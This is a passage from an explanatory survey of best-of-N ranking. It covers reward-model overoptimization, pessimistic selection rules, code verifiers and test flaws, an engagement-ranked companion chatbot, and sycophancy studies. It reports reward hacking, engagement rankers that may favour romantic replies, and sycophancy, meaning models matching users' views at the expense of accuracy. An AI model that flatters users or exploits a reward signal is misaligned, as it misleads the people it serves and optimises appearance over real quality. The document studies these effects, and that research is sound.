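| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

Quality peaks at about 148 candidates. By 10,000 it has fallen to 0.81, about the same as with nine. The curve is nearly flat around the peak, so generating only 64 candidates lowers quality by about 1% and saves more than half the computation.

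The best pool size depends heavily on the ranker, so a size that works well with one reward model may be much too large for another. If β were 0.5 instead of 0.25, quality would peak at about six candidates and reach only 0.50. If β were 0.125, the peak would be at roughly 24 million candidates, more than anyone would generate for a single request.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

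Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while training once on four times as many helped substantially. More data also helped in the WebGPT experiments, where doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8% and doubling its size raised it by only about 0.4%.

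A larger generator did not make overoptimization worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced their 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, ranking improved quality less, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

The divergence is less useful for comparing ranking with training. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same improvement, and its gold scores followed a different curve, d(α − β log d). At equal proxy scores, the two methods behaved much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score.

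The main limitation is that the experiments used the gold model in place of human judges. Unlike people, it is always consistent, and it belongs to the same family of models as the proxies, which may make it easier for them to approximate. The experiments are good evidence for the shape of the curve, but we can infer little about other rankers or human users from the exact pool size at which it peaked.

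### Why quality falls

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise both follow bell curves, as in the previous section's simple model of a judge, expected quality still rises with the score, though by less than the score does.

For quality to fall, some of the highest scores must belong to bad responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this can happen even if the ranker is accurate on average. For any large N, they construct a case in which the generator writes one particular response with a probability of at least 3/N, and the reward model scores that response much too highly. The response is so rare that it barely affects the average error. But the chance that a pool of N contains it is at least

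1 − (1 − 3/N)^N

which is more than 95%. Whenever it is in the pool, it has the highest score and wins.

To see how this produces a rise and a fall, suppose that the flawed response has a probability of 0.003, a true quality of 0.1 and a score of 1.0. The ranker scores all other responses correctly, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9.

| Candidates (N) | Chance the flawed response is in the pool | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
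|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 5.8% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 26% | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.99 | 0.14 |

This ranker is wrong about three responses in a thousand. A developer who checked it on a few hundred typical responses would probably find at most one flawed response and conclude that the ranker was excellent. That conclusion would be fair with four candidates, but with a thousand, ranking makes the output much worse than picking at random.

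As described earlier, best-of-N makes any text at most N times as likely, so the ranker's average squared error is at most N times as large among winners as among typical responses. If ε is the square root of the average squared error on typical responses, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √N × ε on average. Huang and colleagues prove that losses can grow at this rate. Pool coverage also improves with N, so choosing N means balancing the two effects.

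The construction is a worst case because it places the flawed response where it does the most damage for a given N. An actual reward model may have no such response. Still, reward models learn from typical text, so their errors are plausibly larger for rare text, which a large pool is more likely to contain.

### A pessimistic rule

Huang and colleagues propose a selection rule that limits how much ranking can favour any one response. A setting, here called c, controls the level of caution.

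1. Generate N responses and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, score − t) over the pool equals c.
3. Go through the responses in the order they were generated. Accept each one with probability (score − t) / (highest possible score − t), or 0 if its score is below t.
4. Return the first response that passes. If none does, return one more response without ranking it.

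The rule returns high-scoring responses more often but doesn't always return the highest. For a pool with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, it aims for these chances:

| Score | c = 0.3 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At c = 0.05, the rule is the same as best-of-N for this pool. In a much larger pool, the same c spreads the choice over many responses. If scores run from 0 to 1, no response becomes more than about 1/c times as likely as before, however many candidates the system generates. In the example with the flawed response, c = 0.05 would keep that response's chance of reaching the user at about 2.4% for any large pool. Average quality would be about 0.78, compared with 0.81 for best-of-20 and 0.14 for best-of-1,000.

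Huang and colleagues prove that this rule, with a well-chosen c, achieves the best average quality that any method can guarantee under their assumptions, and that best-of-N does not, even with the best N. If a better reward model has an ε one-eighth as large, the guaranteed loss falls to an eighth under the pessimistic rule but only to a quarter under best-of-N.

They tested both rules on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini generated 8,192 candidates per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single unranked answer, with margins of error of about 1.

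| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The pessimistic rule prevented the damage from the weakest reward model and made little difference with the better ones. Replacing the weakest reward model with Llama-RM improved accuracy much more than changing the rule did. The comparison also favors the pessimistic rule, because the team chose the best c for it but left best-of-N at 8,192 candidates. It shows that the rule helps when N is far too large, but the rule might have no advantage over best-of-N with a tuned N.

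### Is best-of-N good enough?

Sriraman and Block defend the ordinary rule. Adam Block co-wrote both papers, so he is partly revising his own earlier conclusion. The proofs in both can be correct because they start from different assumptions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true quality | Win rate against the generator's own output |
| Measure of the ranker's error | Average squared gap between score and quality | How often the ranker gets the order of two responses wrong |
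| Measure of how far a better model is from the generator | An average of how much likelier it makes its outputs | The part of its probability that exceeds a set multiple of the generator's |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Can fall short of the best possible result | Optimal, up to a logarithmic factor |

They changed the measures because reward models usually learn from comparisons. People say which of two answers is better, and nobody observes an answer's true quality as a number. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, even though that scale doesn't affect which answer is selected.

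Much of the disagreement comes from how success is measured. Suppose almost all of a generator's responses are worth between 0 and 1, but one very rare response is worth 10. A method that misses the rare response may have much lower average quality, but its win rate barely drops, because a response better than 99% of the generator's output already wins 99% of comparisons. Sriraman and Block point out that the earlier proofs rely on such rare responses.

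The choice between average quality and win rate should depend on the task. If someone wants comments on a paper draft, a slightly worse comment and a useless one are both minor disappointments, so win rate is a reasonable measure. If the system suggests a dose of medicine, one dangerous answer in a hundred matters a great deal but lowers the win rate by at most one percentage point. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures rank methods the same way, and Huang and colleagues also expect best-of-N to be nearly optimal with a well-chosen N.

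Best-of-N can still do harm by Sriraman and Block's measures. Their upper bound on the loss includes a term roughly proportional to N times the rate at which the ranker orders responses wrongly. In the flawed-response example, a pool of 1,000 responses would give a win rate of about 15%.

Their guarantee is also useful only for very accurate rankers. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 ordered only about 55% of pairs correctly, with ties counted as half right. At a 45% error rate, N times the error is already 1.8 with four candidates, while a win rate can't fall by more than 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for such a ranker, although ranking may still help in practice.

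Sriraman and Block offer a simpler rule than the pessimistic one for generating many candidates safely. The system generates N responses, keeps the top N/M by score, and picks one of them at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, it picks from the top 50. In the flawed-response example, about 3 of those 50 would be flawed, so the user would see a flawed response about 6% of the time, and average quality would be about 0.83. Generating 10,000 candidates and picking from the top 500 would give nearly the same result.

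The rule prevents a large pool from doing harm, but it doesn't use the extra candidates to find better responses. Someone must still choose M, which is about as hard as choosing N. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when people don't need this protection.

### Penalising unusual responses

Both rules treat responses with the same score alike. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead lowers the scores of responses that are unusual for the reward model, because its scores for those are less reliable.

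A reward model converts each response into a long list of internal numbers before it produces a score. Yu and colleagues train a second, smaller network to predict these numbers from the response. They train it only on ordinary responses from the generator, so it learns to predict well for typical text and badly for unusual text. The system then ranks candidates by

score − w × prediction error

where w sets the strength of the penalty. Training the small network doesn't require any human ratings, and checking a candidate takes about as much computing as scoring it.

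They tested the method with Llama 3.2 3B as the generator, the OASST reward model as the ranker and up to 512 candidates (N) per problem. The small network was trained only on GSM8K problems. MATH-500 has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and then at N = 512.

| Ranking by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
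|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty improved accuracy by 3.3 percentage points at the best N and by 9.6 points at 512 candidates. The paper also reports a 15.5% improvement, but that is the relative difference between the best result with the penalty and the worst-affected result without it. The absolute difference is 11.1 points.

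The combined method did less well on the other two sets. Its accuracy on BigBench-Hard still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% as the pool grew, and picking the most typical response without the reward model's score worked better on both sets. A reward model that makes selection worse when added to a simple check for typicality isn't a good ranker for that task. The penalty reduces the damage, but a developer would be better off with another ranker.

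Accuracy also depended on what the small network predicted. When Yu and colleagues had it predict a random network's output instead of the reward model's internal numbers, accuracy at 512 candidates was 74.9% with a weight of 0.8, compared with 81.0% for their own version. A weight of 0.2 hardly helped.

Favouring typical responses makes sense in school mathematics, where a model's most common answer is often right. It is less suitable for feedback, where a comment that answers one reviewer's particular objection may be unusual because it is specific. Training the small network on responses written for the same objective could reduce this problem, but Yu and colleagues did not test that.

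### Choosing the pool size

The simplest protection is to pick a suitable N and keep the ordinary rule. The proxy score can't be used to choose N because it keeps rising as the pool grows. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this with three generators on GSM8K in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. They stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 problems and ranked them with an OASST reward model. The top-ranked response's average score rose with N for all three generators, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

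A developer therefore needs some evidence of true quality. The most direct approach is to use fully rated pools, like those needed to measure recovery, and calculate the winner's average quality at each N. Schweisthal and colleagues describe a method that needs only one rated response per request, such as the answer a user saw and rated, plus a pool of unrated responses.

The extra responses show where the rated one stands in the ranker's order. If it scores higher than 90% of them, best-of-10 would make it 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9, times as likely as before, and if it scores higher than only half, about 0.02 times as likely. By weighting each rating by this factor, the developer can estimate the average rating that best-of-10 would have received. Schweisthal and colleagues also use a model to predict ratings, and correct its errors with the weighted ratings. The developer can use the same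 data to estimate quality at every N.

The estimates become less certain as N grows. For N = 100, a response at the 90% position has a weight of 0.003, while one at 99% has a weight of about 37. With 1,000 ratings, the estimate depends mainly on the ten or so near the top. If the developer chose the N with the highest estimate, a few ratings that were high by chance could make a very large pool look best.

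Schweisthal and colleagues offer both that simple rule and a safer one. For each N, the safer rule calculates a cautious lower estimate of the improvement over a single unranked response, then picks the N with the highest estimate, or N = 1 if no estimate is above zero. With enough data, ranking is then unlikely to leave users worse off on average than not ranking. The rule may still pick too small an N when there are few ratings, but the flat top of Gao and colleagues' curve suggests that this often makes little difference.

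Induced objectives make it harder to choose N, the number of candidates to rank. A general question-answering system can collect thousands of ratings for one fixed ranker. A system like Poppins writes a new objective for each task, so it has no ratings for that objective when it ranks the first candidates. Its developers could combine ratings from many users and objectives to find an N that works well on average, but the ranker may be reliable for "shorten the abstract" and unreliable for "answer the reviewer on sampling". Until someone has measured this, a small pool is safer because it is unlikely to contain a rare response with an inflated score.

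## Mathematics and code: candidates that can be checked

In mathematics and programming, the objective can be a test that each candidate passes or fails, such as matching a known answer or producing the right output. Researchers can therefore count how many pools contain a correct candidate and how often the ranker picks one. When the candidates are comments on an essay, researchers have to ask the writer to get either count.

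Suppose a generator solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. Pool coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is then 40% with 10 candidates and 99% with 100. That is for a single problem, and a set of problems usually mixes easy and hard ones. Take an invented set in which the generator's success rate is 50% on a quarter of the problems, 5% on another quarter, 0.5% on the third and 0.05% on the last:

| Candidates per problem | Problems with at least one correct candidate |
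|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 85% |

Each tenfold increase adds 22 to 25 points, because it brings the next group of problems within reach. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) often found a similar pattern with up to 10,000 candidates per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one candidate and 7.1% with 10,000. The eight models of the older Pythia family solved none, even with 10,000 candidates.

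A correct candidate is useful only if the ranker picks it. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, separate the two steps:

accuracy = coverage × conversion

Conversion is the share of covered problems for which the ranker picks a correct candidate. In one of their examples, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question was J. Three of the eight candidates answered A, one answered J, one answered F, and three had no readable answer. The pool covered the question, but a majority vote picked A. Unlike recovery, conversion does not correct for lucky picks. If half the candidates in every pool are correct, random choice has a conversion of 50% and a recovery of 0%.

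### Trained verifiers

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of school math problems used in several later studies of ranking. The OpenAI team trained a generator on about 7,500 of the problems, then had it write 100 solutions to each. They labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. For a new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one that the verifier scored highest.

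With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed single answers from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. However, accuracy rose only up to about 400 candidates and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger pools contain more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which is an early example of the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues later measured. The verifier's training labels may have contributed, since they counted a solution as correct if it reached the right number, even through faulty reasoning.

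Choosing the answer by a vote among several high-scoring solutions improved accuracy further. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200. Voting makes it harder for one solution with an inflated score to decide the result.

The generator's answers also had to keep some variety. With longer training, its single answers improved, but 100 attempts became less likely to include a correct one, so the team stopped after two passes through the training problems.

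### AlphaCode

In programming contests, each problem comes with one or more example inputs and their correct outputs, while hidden tests decide whether a submitted program is right. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe how DeepMind's system used the examples to choose from a very large pool:

1. The generator writes up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. The prompts include random topic tags and difficulty ratings, which make the programs more varied.
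2. The system runs every program on the examples and discards those that fail, which removes about 99% of them.
3. A second model writes new test inputs. The system runs the remaining programs on these inputs and groups programs that give the same outputs.
4. The system submits one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten submissions.

The third step works even though the system doesn't know the correct outputs for the new inputs. Correct programs tend to give the same outputs, while incorrect ones can fail in many different ways, so a large group of programs with matching outputs is more likely to be correct.

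AlphaCode's largest model solved 16.9% of the validation problems with a thousand programs per problem and 31.8% with a million. Grouping the programs raised these figures to 21.0% and 34.2%. In ten simulated contests, AlphaCode finished near the middle of the field on average.

AlphaCode kept improving up to a million candidates, while Cobbe and colleagues' verifier peaked at 400. One likely reason is that a program has to run correctly on the examples, which it can't do just by looking plausible. AlphaCode could also submit ten programs instead of one. But the examples are a weak test that thousands of programs often passed. Li and colleagues found that a perfect ranker would have solved many more problems from the same candidates.

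### When there is nothing to run

Brown and colleagues also measured how well a ranker does when it has no program to check the candidates. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to generate solutions to 128 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K. They chose an answer by majority vote, the highest reward-model score, or a vote weighted by those scores. The accuracy figures below are for whichever method gained most from the larger pool.

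| | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Pool coverage | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| Accuracy after selection | 40.5% | 41.4% |
| Conversion | 49% | 42% |

Generating a hundred times as many candidates raised coverage by 15.5 points but accuracy by less than one point. Majority voting levels off because a rare correct answer can't outvote a common wrong one, however many candidates the system generates. The reward model could in principle have selected the rare correct answers, but it didn't.

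Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to GSM8K problems that had reached the expected answer. Over 90% used valid reasoning, so a better ranker would have had valid reasoning to detect. Gains also flattened beyond ten candidates in the Poppins studies, but nobody could tell whether the pool or the judge was responsible. Here the coverage figures show that the flattening was mostly due to the ranker.

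In the paper's best-known result, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The 56% is coverage, the share of issues for which at least one attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. It overstates what a developer with a new bug would get, because that developer usually has no complete set of tests for the fix.

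The tests were also imperfect. For 11.3% of the issues, they could give different results for the same program. Of the 122 contest problems that could be checked, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

### Wrong programs that pass

A test that rejects good programs mainly wastes attempts, but a test that accepts bad ones limits accuracy. Suppose that a generator writes a correct program with probability p, that every correct program passes, and that a wrong program passes with probability f. Out of all its programs, a share p are correct and pass, and a share (1 − p) × f are wrong and pass. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is therefore

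(1 − p) × f / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Chance that a program is correct (p) | Accepted programs that are wrong, f = 5% | Accepted programs that are wrong, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 17% | 4% |
| 5% | 49% | 16% |
| 1% | 83% | 50% |

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. If the system generates programs until one passes, allowing more attempts makes it more likely to return a program, but doesn't make that program more likely to be correct. When p and f are both 5%, accuracy on this problem can't exceed 51%.

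*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on two sets of simple Python tasks. It used each set's standard tests as the ranker and a much larger collection of hidden tests to measure true quality. In one task, a function had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

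Among programs that passed the standard tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often. Several models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs. There may also be a simpler reason. By the formula, even if every model's wrong programs pass equally often, a larger share of the accepted programs will be wrong for a model with a lower p.

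Extra attempts can also do harm across a whole set of tasks. Easy tasks produce a passing program within a few attempts, so programs that pass later come mostly from hard tasks, where a larger share of passing programs are wrong. If a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, accepting a program is worthwhile only when its chance of being wrong is below 1/(1 + c), which is 20% for c = 4. At f = 5%, that limit rules out the last two rows of the table.

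Stroebl and colleagues found that with c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing were free. With lower values of c, the best number was much higher for some models, because their rate of wrong programs rose more slowly. These experiments used tests written by people. Tests written by a language model could also reject correct programs, which the experiments didn't cover.

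Better tests can reduce f considerably. Li and colleagues checked accepted programs by hand and found that 62% of those that passed the original tests for their contest problems were wrong. After they added tests and removed problems with too few, 4% of accepted programs were wrong.

Stricter filtering can also leave the system with nothing to return. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) compares rules for accepting programs from pools of four. In four comparisons, the system returned fewer wrong programs under stricter rules than under a looser one, but only because it returned nothing for those tasks. It never replaced a wrong program with a correct one. This is still an improvement when returning a wrong program is worse than returning none, as it might be in security software.

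### Tests and judges on the same pools

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) compares ways of choosing from the same programs. The table gives the number of correct choices. With the fallback, the system still submits a program when the judge's choice is empty.

| Pools | Number | Judge | Judge with fallback | Public example tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates correct | 359 | 315 | 359 | 359 |
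| Some correct, some wrong | 98 | 61 | 78 | 94 |

Another 41 pools had no correct candidate. Among all pools with at least one, conversion was 96% for the judge with the fallback and 99% for the example tests. The gap was wider in the mixed pools, where the choice matters, at 80% and 96%. The judge alone failed on 44 pools in which every candidate was correct, so a developer should rule out simple faults like empty output before attributing failures to the judge's preferences. On mathematics, where the system had no examples to run, the judge with the fallback chose correctly in 186 of 292 pools and majority voting in 182.

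Judges of code can do considerably better than this. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes Arbiter, an agent that examines each program and decides whether to accept it. Choosing from 64 programs per problem, Arbiter scored 82.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. Random choice scored 66.2% and perfect choice 86.3%, so Arbiter recovered about 82% of the gap between them. The best published alternative scored 73.7%, but that comparison is less certain because the methods used different pools of programs and amounts of computing.

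The possible gain from ranking varies between tasks. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) studies models that turn machine code back into readable source code. With 100 candidates, always choosing the best one beat choosing at random by 16 to 33 points, depending on the setup. These figures exclude inputs for which no candidate compiled, since no ranker could have helped there.

### Correct answers in the wrong form

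A ranker can miss a correct answer because of its format. Ma, Tang and their coauthors kept their ranker fixed and changed the candidates that reached it. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, as the generator, and a version of it trained on GSM8K as the ranker. When the system kept 16 candidates per GSM8K problem instead of 8, coverage rose but accuracy fell:

| Candidates kept | Coverage | Conversion | Accuracy |
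|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.9% | 56.8% | 36.3% |
| 16 | 82.5% | 40.0% | 33.0% |

The team's largest change in accuracy came from correcting how the software read answers. On MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, one version scored 1.0% because it looked for numbers when the questions required letters. Reading the same candidates for letters raised the score to 23.6%. In a separate test, the team varied only how candidates marked their final answer. The ranker's choice changed on about 10% of the questions tested, but overall accuracy hardly changed.

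The team's repair method finishes incomplete solutions, puts answers into the expected form and removes duplicates and leftover instructions. It raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, from 5.6% to 19.2%. Part of this gain may come from extra generation, since the method generates four more completions per question. Even the repaired system did worse than guessing, which would score about 25% because each question has four options.

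In a later comparison with newly generated candidates, accuracy on these questions was 29.8% when the generator was restricted to the required format and 23.2% when its output was repaired. It therefore makes sense to get the format right before generating a larger pool. *Correct but Unselectable* covers only numerical and multiple-choice answers, so it doesn't show how much formatting matters for code or prose.

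### Combining weak rankers

Several mediocre rankers can be combined into a better one if the system can estimate how reliable each one is. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines rankers from a collection of 33 reward models and language-model judges. Weaver turns each ranker's score into a vote on whether an answer is correct, drops the worst rankers, and gives more weight to the more accurate ones.

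To estimate accuracy without labelling thousands of answers, Weaver looks at how often the rankers agree. A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose that three judges make independent errors, and that each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. For two judges with accuracies a and b,

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Suppose judges A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, where a is judge A's accuracy. If A does better than chance, its accuracy is 90%. The same method gives 80% for B and 60% for C.

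Suppose that half of all answers are correct, and that A accepts an answer while B and C reject it. The odds that it is correct are 9 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%, although a simple majority vote would reject it. Weaver's own model also lets a ranker's accuracy differ between right and wrong answers, and needs labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often answers are correct.

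With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, Weaver averaged 87.7% on a group of reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. Running dozens of rankers on every candidate takes a lot of computing, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained one small model to imitate their combined score. This model kept 98.7% of the full system's accuracy and cut the computing needed for ranking by up to 99.97%.

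The weakness is that the calculation assumes the judges make independent errors. Two judges that both prefer long answers will often agree, and this shared bias can inflate their estimated accuracy. Adding more judges of the same kind could make the combined ranker more confident but no more accurate.

### Feedback has no test suite

These methods are hard to transfer to feedback on an essay. A developer could write simple checks, such as whether a comment refers to a passage that exists in the draft. But if 5% of comments would help the writer, and all of those pass the checks along with 20% of the others, 79% of the accepted comments won't help. Adding checks would lower that figure only if the developer knew what made a comment useful to this writer.

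Voting can help identify correct programs because they give the same outputs, but it doesn't show which comment on an essay is better, since two useful comments may have nothing in common.

Tests can only partly check the output of software like Poppins, which writes code to help with tasks like essays. A test suite can show whether the buttons in a generated feedback tool work, but only the writer can judge whether the feedback helped, perhaps only after revising the essay.

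## Chatbot replies ranked by engagement and approval

Casual conversation has no test suite either, and few people would review every reply a chatbot sends them. But they do react to replies by writing back or leaving, asking for a different reply, or tapping a heart. A company can record millions of these reactions and train a ranker to predict them. As in Poppins, the objective is induced, but here it comes from many users' reactions and the same objective applies to everyone.

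### Labels from user behaviour

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes adding a ranker to one of these chatbots. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. The ranker was a reward model built from GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. It took the end of a conversation as input and estimated the probability that the user would react well to the latest reply.

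The team tried three ways of deciding what counted as reacting well:

| User action | The reply counts as good if the user |
|---|---|
| Continuing | sends at least K more messages |
| Retrying | doesn't ask for a replacement |
| Rating | gives it enough stars, out of four |

With K = 2, the last two replies in every conversation count as bad and all the earlier ones as good. These labels need no human raters, so the team could build a dataset of 50 million partial conversations. Star ratings were scarcer because the app asked for them on only 5% of replies. About 84% of the ratings were four stars, and a ranker trained to predict four-star ratings hardly lengthened conversations.

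At each turn, the system sampled four replies and sent the one with the highest score. Sampling eight made conversations about 7% longer than sampling four, and sampling 16 made them about 14% longer. But larger pools cost more and can take longer to generate, and an artificial delay of one second made conversations 3% shorter. The team kept the pool at four replies.

The team ran A/B tests of the rankers, randomly assigning users to the chatbot with the ranker or the same chatbot without it. They compared the average number of user messages per conversation over 12 hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 conversations. Rankers that beat the previous best went into a second test with at least 10,000 new users per group, which measured how many still used the app over the next 30 days. Because assignment was random and the groups were this large, the ranker is the most likely cause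 of any sizeable difference.

### The reported gains

The abstract claims that ranking made conversations up to 70% longer and that this "translates to" a gain of more than 30% in retention, the share of users who come back. The results support the retention figure but not the 70%. The largest reported gain in length is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different version of GPT-J, which added 16% without any ranking. The largest gain from ranking alone was about 51%. Moving from 4 to 16 candidates added 14%. Combining those two gains would give about 71%, which may be where the claim comes from, but the paper doesn't report testing them together. It also has an "X" in several places where a number should be, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

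The retention figure comes from a separate 30-day experiment with three rankers:

| The ranker predicts that the user | Conversation length | Retries | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Continues and doesn't retry | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points. The ranker that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest extra users, so longer conversations don't necessarily mean higher retention. One plausible reason is that users retry when they dislike a particular reply, but they can end a conversation for many reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

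These gains are relative to the chatbot without a ranker. If 10% of users would stay for 30 days without it (an invented figure), a 30% gain means that 13% stay with the ranker.

### What length and retention leave out

The continuation label counts the last replies in every conversation as bad, even when someone stops because dinner is ready or because the chat cheered them up and they can now sleep. It does the same when people who don't pay reach the app's limit of 70 messages a day, unless the team removed those cases.

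The team also left conversations of more than 100 messages out of the average length, because a few very long ones can make an average unstable. Half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000, which was about 530 conversations on the day in October 2022 that the team examined. The cutoff makes sense statistically, but compulsive use would show up mostly in the excluded conversations. The cutoff can also hide part of the ranker's effect, because a conversation that grows from 90 messages to 150 drops out of the average and lowers it.

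Neither measure shows whether the conversation was good for the user. This may matter little for entertainment, since people who keep returning to an interactive story presumably enjoy it. But Chai's chatbots also play friends and mentors. A user who returns to a mentor for good advice counts the same towards retention as one who returns because they are lonely and the mentor always takes their side.

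*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) shows that engagement can diverge sharply from benefit to the user. In the conversations it analyses, when the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. The romantic messages may not have caused the extra length, because people who are already attached to a chatbot may both write more and talk about love. But a reward model learns from correlations whatever their cause, so a ranker trained on such conversations to predict whether the user will keep chatting could learn to favour romantic replies.

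### Sycophancy and best-of-N

Ranking replies by which of two people prefer, instead of by how long people stay, still carries a risk. People often like to hear that they are right, and a ranker can learn this from their choices. Researchers call the result *sycophancy*, which here means matching the user's views at the expense of accuracy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how best-of-N affects sycophancy. Their ranker was a reward model, based partly on human judgements of helpfulness, that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. A version of the earlier Claude 1.3 generated 32 replies to each prompt, and the ranker picked the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 32.

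The team then repeated the ranking with a short exchange added before the conversation. In it, the user asks for an honest answer that ignores the user's own opinions and mistakes, and the assistant agrees. Only the ranker saw this exchange, so the candidate replies stayed the same.

| Form of sycophancy | What the chatbot does | As N grew, with the ordinary ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Changes its answer to fit one the user suggests | Fell |
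| Mimicry | Repeats the user's mistake about who wrote a poem | Fell |
| Feedback | Praises an argument more if the user likes it | The authors report no fall |

Ranking replies by a model of human preferences reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy. But the ranker prompted for truthfulness consistently selected less sycophantic replies than the ordinary ranker did.

These results are consistent if the ordinary ranker rewards both truth and agreement. Suppose half of all drafts repeat the user's mistake and the system ranks two drafts. If the ranker picks the correct draft in 60% of mixed pairs, the user sees the mistake 45% of the time. If it picks the correct draft in 90%, the user sees the mistake 30% of the time. Both rankers improve on the generator's 50%, but the first lets through many mistakes that the second would filter out.

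Mimicry sycophancy fell when the reward model ranked replies, but both mimicry and feedback sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model. The starting models and prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that training itself is worse than ranking.

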